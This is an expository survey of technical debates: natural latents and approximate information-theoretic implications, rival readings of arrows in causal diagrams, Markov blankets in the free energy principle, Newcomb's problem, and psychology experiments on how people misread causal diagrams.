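The authors had expected to base nearly all their later work on natural latents on the result, because it would let them stop using stochastic latents, but they withdrew it. Their September 2025 paper assumes deterministic redundancy from the start, so its theorems don't depend on the withdrawn proof, but they don't apply when someone has found only a stochastic latent.

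Gillen and Harwood still thought the theorem was true. They added up the three errors for the best stochastic latent and for the best deterministic latent, and compared the totals. For binary variables, they found no case in which the deterministic total was more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one. Searches with three-valued observables reached about 1.79, apart from a few larger values that were optimiser failures.

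One approach is to bound the smallest achievable error from above using very simple deterministic latents. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁; X₂). A copy of X₁ mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of H(X₁ | X₂), and a copy of X₂ mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of H(X₂ | X₁). The smallest of these three errors is the upper bound. If two fair bits disagree about 11% of the time, for example, each latent has an error of about half a bit.

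The constant latent and the copies of the two observables aren't enough in general, as a commenter pointed out. Suppose each observable is a string of 2k random bits. The two strings share their first k bits, and the rest are independent. The shared bits are an exact deterministic natural latent, but the constant and the two copies each have an error of k bits. Any proof of the theorem therefore needs a latent that captures only what the observables share.

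In August 2026, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, after about a month of work with large language models. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has total error

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)],

where Λ is any latent at all, Γ is the deterministic one, and C is 1771. Another researcher had formalised the same conjecture independently, and the proof also works for that version.

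Contributors soon lowered C to 698 and then to 96. C can't be less than about 1.948, slightly above the largest ratio Gillen and Harwood found. The size of the constant matters in practice. For two binary observables, the best of the three simple latents never has a total error of more than half a bit. With C = 1771, the theorem improves on this only if the stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.0003 bits, and with C = 96 the threshold is about 0.005 bits. The proof also doesn't construct the latent, and Lorell published no version in prose, so it's hard to see why the theorem is true. A later Lean proof covers any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

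### A stronger version that is false

The theorem bounds the sum of the three errors, so the deterministic latent may have a larger mediation error and a smaller redundancy error than the stochastic one. One contributor wanted to prevent this tradeoff and proposed a theorem in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one, and its redundancy error is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's.

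Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a counterexample. Let X₁ be a fair bit, and let X₂ be a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. The mutual information between them is about 0.531 bits. Let Λ reveal X₁ with probability 1% and otherwise be blank. This reduces the mediation error by 1%, to about 0.526 bits, and the redundancy error is only 0.0047 bits.

A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, so it just misses the requirement. Any other deterministic latent has to distinguish some of the four possible pairs of values, which gives it a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times that of Λ. If Λ revealed X₁ with probability 0.1%, the factor would be 1,000. A stochastic latent can fall between these two cases by being informative at random only some of the time, which a deterministic latent can't do.

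The failure depends on the requirement being exact. If the deterministic latent may have even 0.006 bits more mediation error than Λ, the constant latent meets the requirement and has no redundancy error. This family of examples also doesn't refute a version of the claim that allows the mediation error to grow by a fixed factor greater than 1.

### Agents who almost agree

The translatability theorem for Alice and Bob assumes that they make exactly the same predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that if their predictions are only close in KL divergence, their natural latents need not contain nearly the same information.

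Suppose a channel takes an input X₁ of a million random bits and produces an output X₂ of the same length. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, so that X₂ equals X₁, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken, so that X₂ is random and unrelated to X₁. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Fifty bits of evidence would be enough to move either of them to the other's view, and the KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in both directions.

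The input is a natural latent for Alice, and a constant is a natural latent for Bob, both with errors of about a billionth of a bit. Their latents differ by a million bits, although the KL divergence between their distributions is only 50 bits. By making the channel longer and the mixing probability smaller, we can make the errors as small as we like while the gap between the latents grows exponentially faster than the KL divergence.

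Fifty bits is small only compared with a million. Alice and Bob disagree about nearly everything that will happen, so it isn't very surprising that they use different concepts. The example is harder to dismiss if Alice thinks the channel works with probability 1% and Bob thinks it works with probability one in a billion. The KL divergences between their distributions are then about 0.22 and 0.015 bits, and both expect the channel to be broken. A constant is natural for Bob to within 0.001 bits. For Alice it has a mediation error of about 10,000 bits, because she gives a 1% chance to the observables sharing a million bits. Her natural latent is the message if the channel works and a blank if it doesn't, with an error of about 0.08 bits for each observable.

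The post considers several remedies, including a different measure of closeness, a theory in which both agents look for latents over a single true distribution, and a more careful choice of latents. If Alice and Bob each build a latent by resampling the observables, the two latents in the original example still differ by about a million bits. But what each value of the latent implies about the observables differs between the agents by only about 100 bits on average. The post later adds a general bound of this kind, though it weakens as the number of observables grows.

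Some commenters doubted that this behaviour was a defect. They pointed out that a short paper describing one decisive experiment can change how researchers describe a whole system, so a small update should sometimes change an agent's concepts. That may be right about agents, but it means Alice can't infer that her concepts will translate just because her predictions are close to Bob's.

### Which implications survive approximation

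Researchers in database theory and information theory have studied the same problem for ordinary independence statements. Suppose some exact independences imply another, but the premises hold only approximately. For some implications, but not all, the conclusion's error is at most a fixed multiple of the total error in the premises.

If a single Bayesian network holds to within ε, measured by KL divergence, then every independence that d-separation gives also holds to within ε. Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, proves that if d-separation in a graph gives the independence of A and B given C, then I(A; B | C) is at most the total error of the independences used to build the graph. That total is the diagram's KL error. Kenig also shows that the bound can't be multiplied by a constant below 1 and still hold for every graph. Wentworth and Lorell's general bookkeeping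 rule gives the same bound for probability distributions.

When the premises come from several diagrams, there may be no fixed multiple of their error that bounds the error in the conclusion. *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (Kenig and Suciu, 2018) gives an example with four binary variables. The premises are that C and D are independent given A, C and D are independent given B, A and B are independent, and B and C are independent given D. If all four hold exactly, C and D are independent. The counterexample to an approximate version has four possible outcomes, whose probabilities depend on a small probability t.

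| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ − t |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ − t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | t |

The first three premises hold exactly. For instance, C is always 0 when A is 0, and D is always 0 when A is 1, so C and D are independent given A. The fourth fails only because B and C are never both 1 when D is 0. If they were independent, both would be 1 with probability of order t², so the premise's error is also of order t². But the conclusion's error, the mutual information between C and D, is about t bits. This is about 34 times the premises' total error when t is 0.01, and about 350 times when t is 0.001.

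The conclusion does still become more accurate as the premises do. Kenig and Suciu use an inequality by František Matúš that holds for every whole number k:

I(C; D) ≤ I(C; D | A) + ½(k + 3) I(C; D | B) + I(A; B) + ½(k − 1) I(B; C | D) + (1/k) I(B; D | C).

The last term isn't one of the premises. Choosing a large k makes it small, but also multiplies two of the premises' errors by a large number. If the premises have a total error of η and the variables are binary, the best choice of k gives a bound of roughly √(2η). For example, if η is one millionth of a bit, the conclusion's error is at most about 0.0014 bits. Kenig and Suciu prove a similar result for every implication that also holds for sets of entropies that distributions can approach but may not reach.

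An inequality that holds when its premises are exact can fail when they hold only approximately, however small the errors. *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points* (Kaced and Romashchenko, 2012) studies an example that Zhang and Yeung proved in 1997. If A and B are independent, both on their own and given C, then I(C; D) is at most I(C; D | A) + I(C; D | B). Kaced and Romashchenko show that adding multiples of the errors, I(A; B) and I(A; B | C), to the right-hand side can't make the inequality hold for every distribution, however large the multiples. In some sequences of distributions, both errors go to zero while the original inequality keeps failing by a fixed amount.

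The intersection property also fails when independences are only approximate. It is valid for exact independences under positivity, but *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Kenig, 2023) shows that it has no approximate version even then. The earlier example of two fair coins that almost always match shows why. As mismatches become rarer, the first coin's result satisfies both redundancy diagrams with smaller and smaller errors, but it still gives 1 bit of information about the coins. Markov networks, which use undirected graphs, need the intersection property to derive the independences that their separators represent from independences between single pairs of variables. Kenig concludes that if the pairwise independences are only approximate, the independences represented by the separators are not guaranteed.

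The resampling theorem doesn't quite fit into this framework, because it requires Λ′ to have the same distribution as Λ given X₂, and no list of independences can express that. For ordinary independences, an author can check whether an implication follows from the basic inequalities of information theory, namely that entropy never falls when we add a variable and that conditional mutual information is never negative. If it does, the error in the conclusion is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the premises. That multiple is 1 in the Frankenstein rule, but the general bound that Kenig and Suciu prove is (2ⁿ)! for n variables, or about 21 trillion for four, so a proof that a multiple exists is of little use without a reasonable value for it.

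## One arrow, several meanings

Arrows in the natural-latent proofs describe only how a joint distribution factorises, while arrows in causal influence diagrams stand for causes or for what an agent can see. Some authors draw an arrow from A to B because A appears in the formula for B, or because B follows logically from A.

| Reading | What A → B allows | What leaving it out claims |
|---|---|---|
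| Factorisation | The term for B may depend on A | B is independent of A given B's parents, unless A is a descendant of B |
| Causal effect | Setting A may change B directly | Setting A does not change B while B's parents stay fixed |
| Information | The agent choosing B may use A | The agent chooses B without seeing A |
| Function | A may appear in the formula for B | The formula for B does not contain A |

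Two variables can need an arrow between them under one reading of a diagram but not under another. Suppose the doctors at a hospital have always ignored a certain blood test when choosing a treatment. A Bayesian network of the hospital's records then needs no arrow from test to treatment. An influence diagram for a new doctor who sees the result needs one, because in that diagram the arrow shows what information the doctor could use.

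Functional arrows can also differ from causal ones. The average of three measurements is a function of them, and changing a measurement changes the average. But a causal graph usually lets us ask what would happen if someone changed a node's value without changing its parents. That is impossible for the average, because measurements of 1, 2 and 3 always average 2.

### Re-rooting a chain

The chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ and the fork X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ both mean that X₁ and X₃ are independent given X₂. Their factorisations are equal because P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) and P(x₂) P(x₁ | x₂) both equal P(x₁, x₂). *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* calls this the re-rooting rule, which works for chains of any length. If a distribution satisfies one of these diagrams only approximately, it satisfies the others with the same error, so no amount of passively collected data can distinguish them.

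The two diagrams imply different effects of interventions. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x from outside, which deletes the arrows into X and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Suppose all three variables are fair bits and neighbouring ones agree 90% of the time. Under do(X₁ = 1), the probability that X₃ = 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in the chain, but stays at 0.5 in the fork. Under do(X₂ = 1), the probability that X₃ = 1 is 0.9 in both diagrams, but the distribution of X₁ changes only in the fork.

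Re-rooting is therefore safe in a proof about a fixed distribution but not in a causal diagram. Re-rooting D → M → U at M gives D ← M → U, which has no directed path from the decision D through M to the utility U. The graphical criterion would then rule out an instrumental control incentive that may well exist.

### Dawid's warning

The statistician Philip Dawid has long objected to sliding from one reading to another. Dawid (2010), in *Beware of the DAG!*, criticises attempts to draw causal conclusions from independences in observational data, and argues for separating formal causal language from intuitive causal assumptions. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph.)

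Dawid (2024) argues in *What Is a Causal Graph?* that a graph is a geometric object, with no connection to probabilities or causes until someone supplies a rule for reading it. The rule for a Bayesian network yields only conditional independences. Independence is symmetric, so the direction of an arrow in a Bayesian network has no meaning of its own and only helps the reader apply the rule. Dawid compares arrows to the contour lines on a map, which are useful but do not correspond to anything visible on the ground. He uses the term "reification" for treating them as if they did.

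According to Dawid, this mistake underlies much of causal discovery. Researchers look for independences in data, draw a graph that represents them, and then reinterpret its arrows as causes. The last step requires an assumption that the data do not supply. Verbal definitions don't solve the problem either. Under a common definition, by Hernán and Robins, a missing arrow means there is no direct causal effect, and the graph includes every common cause of its variables. Dawid replies that to check such a graph, we would already need to understand "direct causal effect" without referring to the graph, and that few people have tried to explain the term that way.

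His own solution is to add a node for the intervention. The regime indicator F₁ is not random. It is 0 or 1 if someone sets X₁ to that value, and idle if nobody interferes. An arrow from F₁ to X₁ turns the earlier diagrams into

F₁ → X₁ → X₂ → X₃

F₁ → X₁ ← X₂ → X₃.

The ordinary test for independence now distinguishes them, once it is extended to allow nodes that aren't random. In the first, the distribution of X₂ and X₃ given X₁ is the same whether X₁ arose naturally or by intervention. In the second, X₂ and X₃ have the same distribution in every regime, so X₁ has no effect on them. Both claims are about what would happen, so an experiment could refute either one.

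A single indicator doesn't give every arrow a causal meaning. F₁ → X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ is still equivalent to the second diagram above, although the arrow between X₂ and X₃ points the other way. We have to add an indicator for X₂ or X₃ to give that arrow's direction a causal meaning.

### Pearl's reply

Dawid made the same case in a 2021 paper on the foundations of causal inference, and Pearl replied in *Causation and decision* (2022). Pearl's main objection is that nobody can add the indicators correctly without already knowing the causes. Suppose U affects both X and Y, and X affects Y. Every pair of variables is joined by an arrow, so the graph entails no independences, and reversing all the arrows doesn't change that. But adding an indicator for X to the original graph implies that intervening on X does not affect U, while adding it to the reversed graph implies that intervening on X does not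 affect Y. Whoever adds the indicator must therefore rely on causal information from the arrows already in the graph.

Pearl also thinks that graphs are closer to how people store such knowledge. After 37 years of working with Dawid's independence notation, he still can't tell from a list of its statements whether a symbol is missing, but he never doubts that a graph represents what he knows. This is one expert's introspection, though, and experiments have found plenty of confusion about arrows among other readers. For Pearl, an arrow from X to Y means that Y "listens to" X, or formally, that Y is a non-trivial function of X and other factors. This definition includes causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon, which affects the tides.

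Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, answers that Pearl has misunderstood the proposal. Dawid starts with a graph that already contains the indicators, rather than adding them to an arbitrary observational graph. Pearl starts with the same graph but leaves the indicators out, "taken as understood". Both approaches therefore assume that each variable's distribution given its parents is the same however the parents got their values. Dawid wants to state this assumption explicitly, so that readers are more likely to question it, and to be able to omit interventions that make no sense.

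Once they agree on that meaning, much of the dispute is about notation. *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023) supports this view. It gives a reformulation that is essentially equivalent to Dawid's theory and has the same structure as single-world intervention graphs, a third notation that splits each manipulated variable into two nodes.

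The remaining disagreement is about whether the functional reading adds anything legitimate. Let X and E be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and suppose that only X and Y appear in the graph. In the first model Y = E, and in the second Y = X xor E. In both, Y is a fair coin whatever anyone does to X, so no experiment on X and Y can distinguish the models. Dawid's reading requires no arrow from X to Y in either model, while Pearl's functional reading requires one in the second. If we observe X = 0 and Y = 1 and ask what Y would have been had X been 1, the first model gives 1 and the second gives 0.

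Pearl sees the ability to express such counterfactual questions as a strength of functional models, since Dawid's framework can't express them, but Dawid considers the answers unresolvably ambiguous. Clearer notation wouldn't settle this disagreement. It matters for incentives because the definition of an instrumental control incentive compares the utility of the actual decision with a counterfactual utility. The functional reading is easier to defend for engineered systems than in medicine, because the designers may know the functions.

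### From a screen to a skin

In the stitching rule, a Markov blanket separated a control system from its environment. A single variable in a Bayesian network also has a Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents (its co-parents). Given these, the variable is independent of everything else in the network. The co-parents are needed because a shared child is a collider. In the burglar-alarm network, the blanket of "burglar" consists of the alarm and the earthquake, although earthquakes and burglaries are unrelated.

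Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory in neuroscience and biology, uses Markov blankets to separate an organism from its surroundings. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) traces the change in the term's meaning to Friston's 2013 simulation. In the simulation, particles move through a fluid and affect nearby particles by Newtonian and electrochemical forces until they form a blob. The analysis then has four steps.

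1. Draw an arrow from one particle to another if the first affects the second electrochemically.
2. Choose the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states.
3. Treat the arrows as a Bayesian network and find the blanket of the internal states from their parents, children and co-parents.
4. Divide the blanket into sensory states, which have external parents, and active states, which do not.

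When plotted in space, the blanket surrounds the internal particles like a cell membrane. This is unsurprising because the forces are short-range, so whatever interacts directly with a cluster must be near it. The third step also changes what the arrows mean. They first represent physical influences, which can run in both directions, but in a Bayesian network they describe a probability distribution and cannot form cycles. Bruineberg and colleagues add that the analysis ignores the Newtonian forces without explanation, and that a different threshold for drawing an arrow would give a different network.

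"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" proposes the name "Pearl blanket" for a set of variables in a statistical model and "Friston blanket" for a supposed boundary in the world. Some authors switch between the two within a page. Allen and Friston wrote in 2018 that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", and soon afterwards that a system's boundary is "known technically as a Markov blanket". The first phrase describes a model, while the second identifies part of the model with part of the organism.

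The critique's best example is the knee-jerk reflex, where the patient's blanket can include things that are not plausibly part of the patient's boundary. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate spinal neurons, which move the leg. If the brain's command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is a co-parent, so the hammer is part of the blanket. If the spinal neurons are the internal state instead, the blanket includes a stranger's kick, because a kick can also move the leg.

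The blanket also depends on how much detail the modeller includes. If we add the tendon between the hammer and the spinal neurons, the tendon replaces the hammer in the blanket of the brain's command. This happens to give a more sensible boundary, but adding more nodes could move it again.

When they introduce these networks, Bruineberg and colleagues mistakenly write that the lack of a directed path between two nodes represents marginal independence. In their own alarm network, two neighbours both phone when they hear the alarm. Their calls are dependent, as the paper correctly points out, yet no directed path joins them. Bruineberg and colleagues are reading the arrows as routes of influence here, which is the habit that the paper warns against.

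### Two definitions of a blanket

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) identifies a related confusion in the mathematics. Some papers define a blanket by the dynamics, so that external and internal states do not affect each other directly. Others define it by the long-run distribution, so that external and internal states are independent given the blanket's current state. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither condition implies the other, although one later work on the free energy principle had stated that the first implies the second.

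The first does not imply the second when the internal state has memory. Suppose the weather is sunny or rainy with equal probability and rarely changes. A sensor is wrong 10% of the time, independently at each reading, and an internal state stores the previous reading. The weather affects the internal state only through the sensor. If the sensor now indicates sun, the probability of sun is 90%, but it rises to nearly 99% if the stored reading was also sun and falls to about 50% if it was rain. So the current reading does not screen off the weather from the internal state. A diagram with one node per component hides this because its arrows represent effects from one moment to the next, while screening off is a relation between variables at a single moment.

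Circular motion shows why the converse fails too. Let x be external and y internal, with

rate of change of x = −x + 2y + noise

rate of change of y = −y − 2x + noise,

where the noises are independent and equally strong. Each variable directly drives the other, yet their long-run distribution is a round Gaussian, in which x and y are independent. Any blanket variables unrelated to both would satisfy the second condition and not the first. Physicists call such circulation solenoidal flow.

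Biehl and colleagues then turn to the claim that an organism's internal states behave like Bayesian beliefs about the outside world. Friston compares two expressions for how the system moves, one of which contains an additional KL divergence between the "belief" encoded by the internal states and the correct posterior. For the expressions to match, certain gradients of this divergence must be zero, and Friston concludes that the belief equals the posterior. But a divergence that stays at 1 bit also has zero gradient, even though the two differ. Biehl and colleagues also give a counterexample to the lemma that a suitable belief always exists, but add that the general idea might still be worth pursuing.

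Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) that some of the observations are correct but "none confound" the principle. They treat the critique as addressing an early formulation, and focus on which solenoidal couplings a system with a blanket can have and on how exact and approximate Bayesian inference differ. Both are reasonable repairs to the theory, but they are also concessions about the original argument, because a result that needs restrictions on the couplings does not hold for every system with a blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues note that later papers by Friston's group include some of the missing assumptions.

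If an author specifies the dynamics and which independence counts as a blanket, mathematicians can settle whether a system has one. That leaves open whether any blanket marks a real boundary, and if so, which one. *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors* (Friston, 2022) asks whether there is a privileged Markov blanket. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) objects to a sharp division between useful fictions and real boundaries and proposes a continuum. Another commentary, *There is no "inference within a model"*, argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head. That seems right, because the choice of variables already decides much of the answer.

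### Newcomb's problem

In the other dispute, about Newcomb's problem, a node may stand for the output of an algorithm. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take only that box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

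The central part of the diagram is a fork, Act ← Z → Prediction. In graphs for causal decision theory, Z is the agent's physical state when the predictor studied it. The theory evaluates an option a by

E[U | do(Act = a)],

which cuts the arrow from Z to the act and leaves the prediction alone. If the opaque box contains the million with probability p, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000p on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both.

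Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in a 2017 paper of that name. In their graphs, Z is the output of f, the mathematical function that the agent's decision procedure computes. The predictor also computes f, or something close to it, to work out what the agent will do. The theory evaluates an option by

E[U | do(f = a)],

which changes the act and the prediction together. Taking only the opaque box is now worth $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth $11,000.

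This resembles the earlier fork, in which setting X₂ changed X₃ but setting X₁ did not. The two theories involve interventions on different nodes, but the arrows also have different meanings. An arrow from the agent's earlier brain state to the prediction stands for a physical process, such as a scan, while an arrow from f to the prediction stands for the fact that a correct calculation of f must give f's actual value.

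Functional decision theory doesn't simply treat the act as evidence. Suppose a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of a higher cancer risk, but the agent's decision function, f, has no effect on the gene, so the theory gives the agent no reason to abstain.

### Setting the output of an algorithm

An intervention on a physical variable describes a possible event, such as someone ringing an alarm by hand, but an intervention on the function f seems to require a mathematical fact to be different. If f returns "both boxes" for this problem, a world in which it returns "one box" is like a world in which 7 × 8 is 54. Given the graph, we can still compute an answer with the ordinary rules for the do operator, but those rules don't specify what the answer describes.

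One of Dawid's regime indicators for f would need a regime in which f has another value, and there isn't one. An engineer can change the agent's program, but the original function still returns the same value. If the engineer changes the program before the predictor studies the agent, the prediction changes along with the act, which gives the numbers of functional decision theory. A change made afterwards affects only the act and gives the numbers of causal decision theory.

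Defenders can reply that ordinary deliberation has a similar problem. In a deterministic world, an agent that will take both boxes could take just one only if the past or the laws of physics were different, yet causal decision theorists still evaluate that option. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to impossible hypotheticals as such. But causal decision theorists can use experiments to decide which arrows leave the act, while Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would follow from a different output of f.

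The philosopher William MacAskill made this point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Whether the two compute the same function depends on what the minus sign means to their users. If no fact about the machines settles this, no fact settles whether a diagram should have arrows from the function f to both displays. MacAskill also imagines a range of predictors, from those that use a crude statistical cue to those that simulate the agent in full. At some point in this range, the diagram has to gain an arrow from f, and the recommended choice may change when it does.

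People who agree on the graph and the meaning of its arrows can still disagree about rational choice, as another of MacAskill's examples shows. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor put a bomb in Left if it foresaw that the agent would take Right, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor has left a note telling the agent that the bomb is there. Causal decision theory recommends paying the $100. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends Left, because an agent whose function returns Left nearly always avoids both the fee and the bomb. Defenders who accept this answer judge the function by its results across all the cases in which someone might compute it, while critics judge the choice of an agent who can already see the bomb.

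## What experiments show about misreading diagrams

Pearl finds causal graphs easy to read after decades of working with them. Psychologists have tested less practised readers by giving them a few variables and the causal links between them, in a diagram or in words, and asking them to estimate probabilities. According to *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025), more than a dozen studies have found that people use information that the causal structure makes irrelevant.

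### Using information that the diagram makes irrelevant

Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, tested 51 undergraduates on a chain, a fork and a collider. The variables X, Y and Z were quantities in the human body, such as how much protein the gut absorbs, and each could be high or low. For each diagram, the students looked at the arrows and the measurements of 32 fictional people, one person at a time. They then estimated how many of 20 new people would have a high value of one variable, given one or both of the others. They earned 8 cents for each correct answer. Rottman and Hastie told them to ignore what they knew about physiology and to assume that no other variables mattered.

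In the chain and the fork, a high effect was 75% likely when its cause was high and 25% likely when its cause was low. Once we know Y, Z gives no further information about X, so if Y is high, the correct estimate of the probability that X is high is 75%, whatever Z is.

| Diagram | What the students knew | Correct chance that X is high | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y high, Z high | 75% | 78% |
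| X → Y → Z | Y high, Z low | 75% | 59% |
| X ← Y → Z | Y high, Z high | 75% | 77% |
| X ← Y → Z | Y high, Z low | 75% | 65% |
| X → Y ← Z | Y high, Z high | 60% | 70% |
| X → Y ← Z | Y high, Z unknown | 71% | 59% |
| X → Y ← Z | Y high, Z low | 100% | 69% |

Changing Z from high to low reduced the average estimate by 19 points in the chain and 12 in the fork, although it should have made no difference. Of the 51 students, 44 gave higher estimates when Z was high, and for 19 of them the difference was statistically significant. No student made a significant error in the opposite direction.

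The students couldn't easily have learned the right answer from the data alone. In the chain, only four of the 32 people had a high Y and a low Z, and three of those four had a high X. But the diagram had no arrow between X and Z, which gave the students information they couldn't get from such a small sample.

The collider has the same structure as the sprinkler example, where wet grass and a switched-off sprinkler mean that it must have rained. None of the 32 people had a high Y with both causes low, so if Y is high and Z is low, X must be high. In that case, the students put the chance of a high X at 69% on average. They gave almost the same estimate when Z was high, although the correct answers are 40 points apart. When they knew nothing about Y, they correctly treated the two causes as independent, estimating 51% and 52%. They failed only to account for the dependence between the causes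 that appears once the effect is known.

One possible excuse is that "high" and "low" are vague. Someone who learns that Y is high but Z is low might suspect that Y is only just high, and lower their estimate of X accordingly. Rottman and Hastie therefore ran a second study, in which 50 undergraduates saw exact values between 0 and 100.

For the fork, each extra point of Z raised the students' estimates of X by 0.06 to 0.31 points (95% confidence interval), when the correct effect is zero. For the chain, the interval was −0.06 to 0.20, so the error may have disappeared there. For the collider, the students did now lower their estimate of one cause when the other was higher, but only by 0.14 to 0.42 points for each point, instead of 0.8. Unlike the first group, they also treated the two causes as related even when they knew nothing about the effect.

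### The same error without a diagram

Other people make the same mistake without seeing a diagram. In a 2025 experiment, Rehder described the causal links in words to 112 undergraduates. In one version, low interest rates cause small trade deficits and high retirement savings, and both of these affect job mobility. The graph of these links is a diamond with interest rates at the top, trade deficits and retirement savings in the middle, and job mobility at the bottom. If we know the interest rate but nothing about job mobility, the trade deficit gives us no information about savings.

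The descriptions stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to rely on memory. Even so, when every cause made its effect more likely, they rated one middle variable on average 9.6 percentage points more probable if the other middle variable was present than if it was absent.

Rehder then changed one of the two lower links so that the cause made its effect less likely. This does not change the graph or the independences it implies, but the average error fell to 2.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Each of the two groups that saw a negative link had fewer than 30 people, so a small error may remain.

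Rehder had predicted this result from a model in which people imagine possible cases one after another, starting with a case that agrees with every causal link. If all the links are positive, the variables in the starting case are either all present or all absent. In the model, people imagine fewer than about 20 cases, which gives too much weight to those near the starting point and makes the variables seem more closely related than they are. With one negative link in the diamond, no case agrees with all four links, so people have no preferred starting point and the bias disappears.

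The successful prediction supports the model, but a simpler explanation is that people may treat a blocked path as slightly open. In the all-positive diamond, the path through X and the path through Z would then both lead people to expect the middle variables to go together. With one negative link, the path through Z would lead them to expect the opposite, and the two effects would roughly cancel. This also fits an earlier finding by Rehder that the error changes direction in a fork with one positive and one negative link. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, but in both, people respond to whether the links are positive or negative and largely ignore whether the path is blocked.

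People can also make the error without knowing the causal structure. Derringer and Rottman (2018), in *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, recruited 230 people online to learn about fictional microbes. Participants had to work out how features such as colour and shape were related from 55 to 58 examples. In the data that fitted a chain or a fork, the chance of one outer feature was 83% when the other two features were both evidence for it and 80% when they conflicted. Participants' average estimates were 75% and 52%.

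Derringer and Rottman's participants also generally gave estimates too close to 50%. For example, when one feature made its neighbour 83% likely, the average estimate was 70%. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists such conservative estimates as one of three known errors in causal reasoning, along with using irrelevant information and failing to explain away. But conservative estimates alone can't explain the gap between 75% and 52%, because the correct answers are almost the same.

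The size of the error varies a lot between studies. Derringer and Rottman report earlier results for chains and forks that range from no error to about 21 percentage points. In Rehder and Waldmann's *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, which compared participants who read about causal links with others who learned from examples, the two differences were 6 and 15 points. Participants in that study did best when they learned only from examples, so descriptions of causes may make the error worse. But descriptions can't be its only source, since Derringer and Rottman's participants had none.

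Answering too quickly does not explain the error either. Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, found in five experiments that deadlines, which usually affect quick and intuitive judgements, made no difference to it. About a quarter of participants made about 60% of the mistaken inferences, whereas Rottman and Hastie found that 44 of 51 students leaned the same way. These findings can both be true if most people lean slightly towards the error and a minority make it often.

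Some of this misreading may be reasonable, since a person who thinks a diagram might have left out a link should give some weight to variables that are irrelevant according to the diagram. Descriptions in words leave even more room for doubt. Rottman and Hastie point out that "X causes Y, which causes Z" does not rule out other influences of X on Z. In a graph, the missing arrow from X to Z rules them out, but only for readers who know the convention.

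### Diagrams and everyday decisions

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested causal diagrams on more familiar subjects than the effects of protein absorption, which few people have opinions about. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The options were to walk for 30 minutes every weekend, maintain a healthy diet, avoid friends or watch less television. Zheng and colleagues counted diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight change. Some participants saw only the question, others also read about the causes of weight gain, and a third group saw the same causes as a diagram with a plus or minus sign on each arrow.

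Both forms of causal information made people do worse. Diet was chosen by 88.8% of people who received no causal information, 82.7% of those who read the text and 80.1% of those who saw the diagram. The difference between text and diagram was not statistically significant, so the diagram format was not clearly the cause.

The second experiment was about a man with type 2 diabetes who was meeting friends at a fast-food restaurant. The best advice was to order a chicken salad and go for a bike ride, because this dealt with two causes at once. This time the diagram helped people with no personal experience of the disease.

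| Question and participants | Correct without causal information | Correct with a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Weight, repeated with new participants | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes, people who did not have it | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, repeated with new participants | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |

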